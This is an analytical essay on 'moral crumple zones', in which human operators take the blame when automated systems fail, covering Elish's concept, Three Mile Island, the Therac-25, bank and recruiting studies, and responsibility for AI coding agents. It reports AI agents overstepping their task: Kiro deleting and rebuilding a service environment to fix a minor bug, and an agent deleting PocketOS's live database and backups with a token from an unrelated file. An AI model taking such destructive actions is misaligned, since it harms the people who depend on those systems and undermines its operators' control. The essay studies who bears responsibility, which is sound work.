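# Moral crumple zones and the blaming of human operators when automation fails

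## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The idea comes from the study of autopilots and industrial accidents, and a recent dispute at Amazon raises the question of whether software engineers are being blamed in the same way. In December 2025, Amazon engineers asked the company's own AI coding tool, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. According to the Financial Times, as reported in Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, Kiro deleted and rebuilt the service's environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

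The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" while working at Data & Society, a research institute. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses it for cases in which people misattribute responsibility "to a human actor who had limited control over the behavior" of an automated system. The metaphor comes from car design, where engineers build the front of a car to fold up in a collision and absorb some of the force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person inside a complicated automated system can likewise bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole fails.

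A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in Elish's words, whereas a car's crumple zone sacrifices the machine to protect the human. The operator is whoever is closest to the system when it fails, such as a pilot, a driver, or an engineer running an AI tool. The public continues to believe that the machine works and that one of the people using it failed.

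The word "misattribute" makes the term partly a moral judgement. Investigators can check whether someone had little control over a failure, but a reader can accept that finding and still think the blame was deserved. A driver who has fallen asleep has almost no control over the car when it leaves the road, yet few people would excuse him for that reason. So calling someone a moral crumple zone requires an argument that the blame was misplaced. Elish draws mostly on press coverage and official accident reports. She studies "cultural perceptions of blame", particularly in America, and leaves aside theories of legal liability.

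The idea grew out of a paper on autopilots and cruise control. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced the technical, social and legal history of both devices and found that attention stayed fixed on the human even as machines took over more of the work. The phrase itself turns up in a magazine article from later that year, Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, beside a blunter one, "liability sponges". Elish gave the paper at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, on Friday 1 April 2016, and the preprint of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) went online two days later. The journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* published the finished article in 2019. (Its acknowledgements date the talk to 2015, apparently a slip.)

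By June 2016, Elish had dropped intent from the description of a moral crumple zone. The earlier conference abstract, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes the human as a component "that is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. In Elish's June article for Slate, *Why Do We Blame Humans When Automation Fails?* (2016), the human "bears the brunt". Under the later wording, a moral crumple zone can form in a system whose designers all meant well.

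### Cause, blame, liability and discipline

"Responsible" can mean at least four things in these arguments, and they need not all apply to the same person. Suppose a self-driving forklift in a warehouse runs into a rack and smashes a customer's goods.

Ines, a technician, had fitted a new sensor that afternoon. She followed the manual, and nothing about the sensor showed that it was faulty. She caused the crash, in the sense that the forklift would have stopped if she had left the old sensor in place, but she did nothing wrong. Paul, who buys the parts, knew that the batch had failed a test and ordered it anyway because it was cheap. He deserves the blame. Ruth, who owns the warehouse, has never heard of the sensor, but her contract with the customer makes her legally liable, so she pays for the goods. Tom, the night supervisor, was responsible for watching six forklifts on a screen and pressing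 a stop button if one went astray. He had two seconds' warning and pressed too late. His manager gives him a formal reprimand and writes "operator error" in the report.

Tom is the moral crumple zone. But if he had been watching football on his phone, he would deserve some of the blame, and the reprimand would look much less unfair, although Paul would be just as guilty.

A psychological model of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues helps explain why. In this model, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person had both an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Tom plainly had the obligation, but in the first version of the story he lacked the capacity, and much of the dispute over real operators is about whether they had it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, draws on this model and treats moral blame and financial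 responsibility separately. Ruth, for example, pays in full, though nobody need think any worse of her.

### Automation as a matter of degree

Tom's difficulty comes from doing only part of the job. Elish borrows her definition of automation from the researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who define it as any device that does, "partially or fully", what a human did or could have done. Their scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The car industry has its own scale in the standard SAE J3016.

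Responsibility is fairly easy to place near the bottom of such a scale. In 1969, New Jersey driver Milton Packin appealed a speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The judge rejected the argument. Packin had switched the device on and chosen the speed, and according to the Quartz article, his responsibility roughly matched his control.

The problem begins when designers keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who supervises the automated process, approves its actions or takes over when it fails. Approval may amount to clicking "OK". Taking over involves a handoff, when automation returns control to the person, often suddenly and in an emergency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which a medical chatbot recommends medicines that the patient should not have, and the blame goes to the nurse whose job has become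 catching its mistakes.

A nurse can be present without providing an effective check on a chatbot. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) draws on earlier research to list four things a supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A conscientious nurse with a long queue and no view of the chatbot's reasons has self-control and fitting intentions, but little power or information. Longo considers a supervisor in that position to be one in name only.

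AI agents add further steps to the scale. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer, while an ordinary chatbot would only describe them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver whose consent the agent needs only for certain risky steps. At the fifth, the user is an observer.

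Feng and colleagues argue that developers decide an agent's level of autonomy and that the level does not follow from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program with only a calculator may run all night unsupervised, while an agent with dozens of powerful tools may stop constantly for instructions. Anyone working out who controlled an agent therefore has to ask both what it was able to do and how often it had to stop, and different people may have chosen these two settings.

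### An agent with an engineer's keys

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and databases from a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and running them over the internet. An engineer can create or delete a database by clicking a button on a web page called a console or by typing a command. Each request includes credentials that prove who sent it, and the provider's software checks whether the sender has permission to take that action.

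The permissions usually belong to a role, a named set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role is not tied to one person, and anyone who needs it can take it on with temporary credentials. It is like a master key kept at a hotel's reception, which opens the same doors for whoever has signed it out.

An agent running on an engineer's laptop typically uses the credentials it finds there. AWS staff, writing on the company's security blog, call this a governance challenge because the developer decides which identity the agent uses, and without further controls developers often give it their own administrator credentials. An agent with the engineer's credentials can do whatever she can, including deleting a billing service if she is allowed to, because the permission check is the same for both. If the agent has a read-only role instead,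 its attempt to delete anything will fail.

The other setting is how often the agent stops for approval. In its default mode, the tool changes code and runs commands "without asking for approval at each step", according to Kiro's *Autopilot* page. In the command-line version, a user can allow an action, deny it, or trust a tool for the rest of the session. Only the file-reading tool is trusted from the start, and Kiro's documentation recommends not trusting the AWS tool when working on production resources, the live systems that customers depend on. So the complaint that an engineer gave an agent too much access could refer to a choice she made that morning or to a role that somebody else defined years before she joined.

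Contracts are no clearer. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the manuals of four coding agents with eighteen policy documents from seven providers. When GitHub's Copilot agent changes code, the record lists the agent as author and the human as co-author, but the terms for individual users make the human responsible for checking the output. They regard this split as consistent with the risk of a moral crumple zone, but say that, unlike in the cockpit, the human's control is limited by how someone has configured the tool rather than by a lapse of attention or skill. Their documents cannot show that any particular engineer took the blame, because the "user" in such terms is usually an organisation.

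### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

A moral crumple zone comes with a position, whereas a scapegoat can be anyone convenient, such as the new hire or the contractor who has already left. Elish wrote in Slate that the metaphor "isn't just about scapegoating" because automation deflects responsibility systematically, by moving control elsewhere and leaving one person closest to the failure. If Tom's manager fires him, his replacement will face the same problem.

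Elish limits the concept with a case it does not cover, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians had typed the commands, but patients' lawsuits named the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could also detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain, and the machine had plainly failed to work as designed. She expects blame to fall on the operator in the opposite conditions: soon after a well-publicised accident, with a machine that performed as designed and an operator who could tell that something was wrong. A handful of accidents cannot establish such a rule, but it can be tested against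 other cases.

A responsibility gap is nearly the reverse problem. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 as a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility, because the operator could not fully predict what the system would do and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Longo reports that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later split the gap into four. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, nobody able to explain the decision, no public body that accounts for it to citizens, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to have prevented the harm.

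A moral crumple zone puts the blame for a harm on the wrong person, while a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. The two often occur together, because people want someone to blame and the nearest human is at hand. Elish presents her concept as an account of how operators absorb responsibility when gaps arise, and she leaves it to others to explain why they arise. But a crumple zone can also form without a gap. Paul deserved the blame for the forklift all along, and Tom's reprimand drew attention away from him. A true gap requires a new rule about who is responsible, but a better investigation would have been enough in Tom's warehouse.

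### Who should answer

There are three main views on who should be held responsible when an automated system fails under human supervision. Elish and those who follow her argue that operators often take the blame for failures they could not control. This conflicts with an older principle, close to the one the judge applied to Packin, that whoever gives a system its access is responsible for what it does. Others would hold the company responsible instead of the individual, because the company chooses the tools and sets the terms on which its staff use them.

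These moral positions depend on factual claims that can be checked. Did the operator have the time and information to prevent the failure? Did she choose the agent's permissions, and could she have foreseen what it would do with them? Do people generally blame the human more than the machine, or only in a few famous cases? Who lost a job, a licence or money after the inquiry?

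## The case that operators take blame for failures they could not control

Elish's argument is easiest to assess as four claims and a conclusion:

1. Designers, managers, regulators and operators share control over an automated system, and the software makes many of the moment-to-moment choices.
2. Regulators, courts and reporters still look for one human in charge.
3. When they blame "human error", they usually mean the operator's error and not the designer's.
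4. Once the operator has taken the blame, the technology looks sound.

The conclusion is that operators take blame for failures that other people had at least as much power to prevent.

Safety engineers would mostly accept the claim about shared control. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on decades of research into disasters, point out that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because of how the components interact. A gauge may work perfectly and still mislead the person reading it in conditions its designer did not anticipate. The question of which part broke, or who made a mistake, may then have no good answer.

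When automation fails, people look for someone to hold responsible. In aviation, US federal rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, with final authority over it. Elish notes that the rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying, and that courts have consistently upheld it. Companies now get similar advice about AI. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Moral Crumple Zone*, describes guidance from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group to "Name a human accountable for every decision". The same guidance calls for governing the whole system, including its developers, but naming a person is much easier. Elish thinks it is reasonable to want a person to be accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it has done.

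Elish observes that people generally use the phrase "human error" to mean the operator's error, which narrows the search for a cause toward the operator. Yet any machine's failure is in some sense a human error, since humans designed the machine. Autopilot certification has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the two work together. If the handoff goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Elish reads the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 this way.

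High hopes for a technology make its operator look worse when it fails. In Slate, Elish quotes the claim "New device makes airships foolproof!" from a 1916 New York Times article. People treat automation as superior to humans until it fails, and then expect a human to have stepped in. Amazon likewise blamed its own outage on "user error", "not AI", which may or may not have been accurate.

### Three Mile Island

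On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, three months after that reactor began commercial operation. This kind of reactor has two loops of water. Water in the first loop carries heat away from the core and heats the water in the second loop, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. The core stays safe only while water keeps moving in both loops.

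At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged filter in the second loop accidentally cut off its water. The reactor and turbine shut down automatically, as they should have, and a backup water supply started. But the backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the core but then jammed open instead of closing, and the core's cooling water began to drain away.

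The operators could not see this happening because no gauge in the control room directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted. Investigators linked no deaths directly to the meltdown.

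Elish traces these failures to people outside the control room. The clogging had caused problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The workers who tested the valves had cut corners at the direction of managers who wanted to save time and money. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, thought valve maintenance was neglected and under-regulated at nuclear plants generally. The control room's designers had made the water level available to the automatic system but not to the operators who could override it.

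Newspapers mostly wrote about the operators. On 11 April, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May began with the claim that the operators had made a small accident much worse "because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor". That reason helps excuse the operators, but only at the end did the article explain that the plant's design had made it hard to control.

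The company that ran the plant did not consistently push this story. Its press releases were among the sources for the early coverage, but by that summer, according to Time's *Human error is to blame*, it was showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". The company was then spreading the blame more widely than the magazine's headline did. Time called the film's explanation glib and suggested that a new report by the NRC's staff might force the company to edit it.

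The official inquiry, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny, wrote that the "equipment was sufficiently good that, except for human failures", the major accident would have been a minor incident. Elish quotes this as evidence that even the experts contrasted failing humans with functioning technology.

The sentence is less damning when read with the commission's formal findings. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island listed "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" as causes. It found that broken equipment had started the accident and had helped to stop the staff from recognising what was happening, and that deficient training had left them unprepared. The staff included engineers and supervisors as well as operators, so "human failures" covered more than the operators' mistakes. A news item in a magazine published by the American Institute of Physics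 described the operators as "not entirely to blame". But the narrower reading, that the operators were at fault, persisted. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened.

All of this evidence concerns blame in print. Elish does not check whether any of the operators later lost a job or a licence, so the evidence does not show that they were also the ones who bore the consequences.

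### Why the Therac-25's technicians escaped blame

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose known overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). In Elish's account, a technician who quickly typed a wrong series of commands could trigger a dose while the screen showed an error meaning that no dose had gone out, so the technician would deliver another. An abstract of Leveson and Turner's article acknowledges that operator error sometimes played a part, but attributes the overdoses mainly to faulty software and the manufacturer's poor engineering.

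Operators made mistakes in both cases, but the press blamed the humans at Three Mile Island and the computer in the Therac-25, so the presence of operator error cannot explain the difference. Elish's three conditions for a crumple zone may explain it: early publicity, an operator who can tell that something is wrong, and a machine that performs as designed.

Timing matters because the first explanations come from whoever is issuing press releases, long before anyone has traced the causes. Elish argues that the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame because a delay of nearly two years gave inquiries time to blame the manufacturer, but this does not fit the dates very well. The New York Times story she cites appeared on 21 June 1986, about a year after the first overdose and months before the last. Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, adds that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.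 The newspaper was blaming the computer while the overdoses were still going on, so a long delay cannot be the main reason.

Whether the operator knew about the problem looks like a more promising explanation. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew they had an emergency but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The Therac-25's screen showed its technicians no sign of an overdose. It is much easier to imagine that a person could have ended an emergency they knew about than one they did not.

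Elish says that the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed and that the design and maintenance were at fault, but a relief valve that jams open is not performing as designed. A better version of the condition might be that no single defect was enough to explain the accident. The Therac-25's software errors were enough to explain its accidents, and a reporter could describe them in two words. At Three Mile Island, the jammed valve led to a meltdown only in combination with the closed valves, the missing gauge and the operators' decision about the pumps. Of these, the operators' decision made the simplest story.

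If this is right, operators should usually expect to be treated like the ones at Three Mile Island. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 accidents were fairly unusual in involving coding errors at all, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought to include. In those accidents the program does exactly what its specification says, so an investigator who looks for a bug will not find one and may blame the operator instead.

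### Workers who answer for an AI's decisions

Most people who work with automation will never face a nuclear meltdown. Two recent studies look at ordinary jobs in which software makes a decision and a person is held responsible for it.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people in settings such as recruitment and shift work, where an AI system's output set the expected course of action. The doctors used AI to flag possible problems but made the final decision themselves. The bank employees had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

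Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One loan officer described two friends with very similar finances who applied for loans. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell them he was sorry. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system had overlooked what mattered in these cases, but they had few ways to correct it. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this situation, in which a worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

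In the third group, a recruiting director could overrule the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Nobody had to justify agreeing with the AI. An investigator could truthfully write that a worker in this position was free to disagree. But the worker has to argue with his colleagues each time he does, so he will probably disagree less often than an outsider would expect.

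This evidence tentatively supports Elish's view, but it has two limits. Lee and colleagues count people as accountable if they must explain a decision or suffer for it, and the bank employees mostly complained about explaining. An awkward conversation with a customer is much less serious than dismissal or a criminal charge. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that each role came mainly from one industry, so some of the differences may be due to banking or medicine rather than to who held the authority.

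For *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) observed and interviewed staff at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and a large consumer-goods firm, over periods of two to six years. In each, managers had given an AI tool a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool but still had to present the result.

At the bank, loan consultants typed in the customer's details and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, which the consultants often found baffling. One asked how somebody with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation". Many kept the screen turned away from the customer and made up a more plausible reason, such as a new income threshold. "How should the customer know?" one said. Mayer and colleagues watched a consultant tell a customer that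 he must have a bad credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted.

These consultants took responsibility for decisions they had not made, but they also hid the fact that the software had made them, because they feared that customers would otherwise see no use for them. A customer who believes that the consultant chose to refuse him has no reason to be angry with the software. Elish describes how a system deflects blame onto its operator, but here the operators helped to attract it. That makes them less innocent than operators in the usual crumple zone, though perhaps just as trapped. The customers got false explanations, and some talked of trying another bank.

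Things went differently at the plant-breeding company, where an AI tool had taken over sorting good seeds from bad. The seed sorters also gave vague reasons at first, usually the seeds' colour. But they dealt with the same supply managers week after week, who complained that "colour" did not help them decide where to send a batch. So the sorters studied the machine's images until they could connect particular patterns to, say, late growth. The managers came to depend on them, and Mayer and colleagues conclude that the sorters' authority grew. At the consumer-goods firm, senior managers had never much respected the recruiters' judgement, but the recruiters found that the AI's scores made their candidates harder to dismiss.

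Answering for a machine's decision can therefore raise a worker's standing, but this seems to depend partly on whether she has enough time and contact with other people to learn what the machine is doing. The consultants usually saw each loan customer only once.

### How well the argument holds up

The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, and Elish writes that their actions "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse. But she objects that the news coverage treated those actions as nearly the whole story, and the commission's findings on training and equipment support her.

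Three Mile Island fits awkwardly with the definition of a moral crumple zone as someone with limited control, because the safety system was running the pumps until the operators switched them off. Their control was limited only if control includes knowing what one's actions will do, as it surely should. A driver whose windscreen has iced over can still steer, but nobody would say that he is in control of the car. We might blame him for not scraping the glass before he set off, but at Three Mile Island, the people who designed the control room and trained the staff were responsible for whether the operators could tell what their actions would do.

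In 1974, five years before the meltdown, Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in aviation accident investigation, proposed a way to separate such cases. He objected that "pilot error" did not explain why an accident had happened, and he wanted separate categories for errors induced by the aircraft's design, errors due to ignorance, and deliberate departures from good practice. Switching off the pumps looks like a mixture of the first two. An operator who deliberately ignored a gauge he could read and understand would belong in the third, and Elish's argument would not excuse him.

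Elish can also be accused of choosing cases that fit her argument. She presents accidents in which she thinks crumple zones formed, and a few chosen examples cannot show how common the pattern is. She does say that not every automated system produces one, and she discusses the Therac-25, which did not. But she derives her conditions from the same few accidents that illustrate them, and with so few it would be easy to find some rule that fits. The studies of workers have a similar weakness, since both teams compared workplaces they had selected for their contrasts. There is also contrary evidence. In a study of more than 1,200 managers, described in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), presenting an AI as an "employee" reduced individuals' accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and increased the AI's by 8.

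The best reply is that Elish's argument requires the pattern to be real and to have a cause, but not to be universal. Her conditions can also be tested, and she would have to revise them if people routinely blamed the operator of an obviously defective machine, or blamed the machine when an operator had visibly failed to act.

A more serious gap is that Elish never explains how to work out the correct attribution of responsibility, although saying that people "misattribute" it implies that there is one. She calls the concept a "provocation" to rethink how responsibility is assigned, so perhaps it is unfair to ask for percentages. We can also tell that an attribution is wrong without knowing the correct one. For example, an article that opens with the operators and does not mention the control room until its last lines gives the operators too much weight.

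A rough test for individual cases is to imagine replacing the operator with another competent person who has the same training and the same gauges. If most such people would have done the same thing, the blame is probably excessive, and firing the operator will not prevent the next accident. The commission's findings on Three Mile Island suggest that many operators would have done the same. The test is much less informative when half of them would have done better, but a jury dividing up damages would still need an answer. The operator might need one too, since Elish warns that people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights.

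## The case that whoever gives a system its access must answer for it

Orosz (2026) argues in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that when an AI agent causes an outage, "responsibility lies with the engineer who didn't set up guardrails" for it. He argues that the agent is no more to blame than a text editor is when a programmer deletes two lines of code and the change crashes a live server. Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, was commenting on press reports of the Kiro outage, and inferred that an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions.

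Guardrails are limits set in advance, such as a read-only role or a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything. The engineer's fault therefore comes before the agent does any harm, and Orosz would hold her responsible even if she was away when it deleted the database. This is a difficulty for Elish's argument, which concerns operators who have little control at the moment of failure, such as a pilot who may get only a few seconds' warning of a handoff. The engineer may have had hours to decide what the agent could access.

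But a text editor changes only what somebody types, while an agent decides what to change. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, accepts this difference but thinks people are just as responsible as before. People used to give software both a goal and a method. A payroll program ran the query somebody had written and put the file where somebody had specified. An agent told to "Resolve this ticket" gets only the goal, so it plans its own steps and improvises if the first attempt fails. But people still choose the goal, the tools, the data the agent can see, the identity it uses and the steps that need approval. Trent therefore concludes that delegation concentrates accountability rather than transferring it.

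Office macros are a closer comparison. A macro is a series of steps in a program such as Excel that a user records once and then repeats with a single keystroke. Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, uses macros to explain how agents work, starting with one that emails a friend for advice on writing macros. Suppose the macro ran whatever the friend sent back without anybody reading it. If it wiped the company's accounts, we would blame the person who set it up that way, even though the friend wrote the code that did the damage. We might blame the friend too. With an agent, a model takes the friend's place, so the only other party to blame is perhaps the company that trained it.

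### Deterrence, excuses and repair

The simplest reason to hold a person responsible is that blaming an agent has no effect on it. Trent points out that nobody can fire it, question it before a regulator or make it pay. Its developer may retrain the model after a bad enough failure, but then the developer is the one responding to the blame.

People can also respond to the prospect of blame before anything goes wrong. Suppose an engineer called Priya wants an agent to fix a bug on a billing page. Lending it her own credentials takes no time, while setting up a narrower role takes half an hour. She has good reason to set up the narrower role if an outage will count against her, but much less if her company will blame any outage on "AI error".

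This argument works only if the person who gets the blame is the one who could have limited the access. Trent writes that "we" choose the agent's tools and identity, but in a large company "we" may be several people who have never met. His list of what goes wrong includes vague goals, excessive permissions, approval steps that are "theater" and tests that never covered the failure. Priya wrote the goal, but somebody else may have set the permissions, approval steps and tests. If another team defined the only role available to her, blaming her gives that team no reason to change it. Trent also thinks real oversight takes time, context, competence and the ability to say no, which are roughly the things Elish's operators lack.

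Another problem is that blame depends on luck. Suppose a colleague lent an agent the same credentials that afternoon and it fixed his bug without incident. He took the same risk as Priya, but only she has to explain herself. A company that cared mainly about deterrence would check what every agent can do before one of them deleted something.

People who hold this view also worry that the agent is an easy excuse. Trent compares "the bot did it" with "the script ran", which security teams do not accept as the finding of an inquiry. They find instead that the script's account had the power to delete a live database. The excuse may be sincere, since MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that people feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions they make with AI. Trent notes that defendants in California civil cases can no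 longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Trent expects the defendants to be mainly organisations, so rejecting the excuse does not mean blaming an individual engineer. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about the AI industry, for blaming its models when its own staff had set the parameters.

Naming a responsible person also speeds up repair and redress. Someone has to stop the agent, tell colleagues what its instructions were and deal with the customers who lost data. This reason holds whether or not that person was at fault, and naming them does not imply that they were.

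### The pilot in command

American aviation law already applies a similar principle in 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot rule that Elish criticises. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* puts the pilot's responsibility and final authority in the same sentence. *Who's the Boss*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, compares this authority to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may even break the other flight rules.

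Airline rules also tie responsibility to authority. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives an airline captain "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft", including over the rest of the crew. It also makes the airline responsible for operational control, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight, so the captain's role does not release the airline from responsibility.

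Such a rule has the advantage that everyone on board knows before take-off who decides, so nobody has to settle the matter during an emergency. But it establishes only an obligation. In the psychological model of blame used earlier to explain Tom's case in the warehouse, blame also requires the capacity to prevent the harm. The rule does not establish whether a pilot had that capacity, because she can be legally in command of an aircraft that she has no realistic chance of saving.

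A similar rule would make engineers responsible for their agents, but it would also have to give them the final say over whether an agent runs and what it can access. Some engineers may not have that authority now.

### Contracts and an expert panel

A software contract can make someone responsible without giving them any more authority. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms for individual users of its Copilot agent make the human responsible for checking the output. This may be reasonable between a vendor and a customer, since GitHub cannot know what every user's code is for. But GitHub wrote the terms and benefits from them, so they are weak evidence about who deserves the blame when something breaks.

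Experts on AI mostly agree that an agent cannot answer for its own actions. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 55% of the 29 experts who responded agreed and 17% strongly agreed, a total of 21 people. Five disagreed and three were neutral.

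Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. He described the result this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that governance necessarily fails when it treats agents as autonomous. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat them as autonomous for high-stakes decisions, but thought it might be fine for others.

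The advice to name an accountable human for every decision comes from the article on the panel, which argues that regulators, courts and boards "need someone to hold responsible". The vote does not quite establish this, because a panellist could agree with the statement and still think that the developer or the employer should be held responsible. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, took roughly that view, pointing to the people who build agents, the companies that deploy them and whoever profits from their decisions.

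Executives seem less settled on the question. BCG cites another survey by the same two organisations, in which 69% thought that "holding agentic AI accountable" would require new ways of managing. That wording implies that a company can hold an AI accountable, which most of the panel would presumably deny.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* suggests that there may be no single culprit when an autonomous system fails. Supporters of naming a responsible person could accept this, because a company with five people at fault still needs a point of contact. SmarterArticles objects that knowing whom to contact does not establish who was in control.

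### Permitting an action and choosing it

An engineer who lets an agent do a thousand things has not chosen the one it does. Similarly, a homeowner who gives a house-sitter her keys has not chosen to have her bedroom repainted. If he repaints it, we blame him, because he should have known better. An agent cannot take that blame, but that is no reason to pass all of it to whoever gave the agent access. How careless that person was depends on what they knew at the time, not on whether there is anyone else to blame. Some of the blame may belong to no one, which is called a responsibility gap.

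A dog also acts on its own initiative without being a moral agent, and the law has dealt with dogs for centuries. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard group's proposal to classify AI agents, as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, and to make whoever controls an agent liable for it. Under a rule like this, a dog's owner might have to pay for a bite she did nothing to encourage. That may well be fair, but the rule, like Ruth's contract with her customer, only settles who pays.

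Sometimes nobody knowingly gave the agent its access. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, along with the backups. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token, a kind of password for programs. It had found the token in a file that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, called "completely unrelated to the task".

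Crane had put the agent to work, and perhaps somebody at the company should have kept such a powerful token out of its reach. But leaving a token where an agent can find it is different from giving it to the agent. Anyone who thinks that whoever gives a system its access must answer for it needs to decide whether leaving the token within reach counts as giving access.

### Foreseeable risk and pressure from employers

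Orosz concedes that agents can cause havoc in ways developers do not expect until they have learnt the hard way. He writes that there is a learning curve and that this type of outage had not happened before.

One reply is that a foreseeable risk is enough for fault. A farmer who leaves a gate open is at fault when a car hits an escaped cow, even if he couldn't have predicted which cow or which car. Likewise, Priya doesn't have to foresee that an agent will delete a whole service to fix a small bug. She is at fault if she knows that it can delete things with her credentials and that agents sometimes take drastic steps nobody asked for. Each publicised deletion makes the next one easier to foresee, so an engineer who gives an agent full access after reading about PocketOS has a weaker excuse than one who did it the year before.

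But if people were at fault for every harm they could foresee, almost everyone would be at fault. Any driver can foresee a crash, and that does not make driving careless. Fault also depends on what precautions were available and how burdensome they would have been. A read-only role would have stopped Priya's agent from deleting the service, but also from fixing the bug. She needed a role that allowed edits and blocked deletions, or a rule that the agent ask first. Her excuse is poor if either would have taken half an hour to set up, and much better if she would have had to wait three weeks for another team.

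She could also have written a more careful request. Trent contrasts "Clean up the environment" with an instruction to delete only records older than 90 days, never to touch live data or backups, and to stop and ask if there are too many records. Writing such an instruction takes almost no effort, but it is a weaker safeguard than a permission because an agent may misread it.

It is harder to blame an engineer for leaving out a safeguard that her employer has not worked out yet. Orosz quotes the Financial Times on a briefing note at Amazon's retail business. The note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the factors in recent outages.

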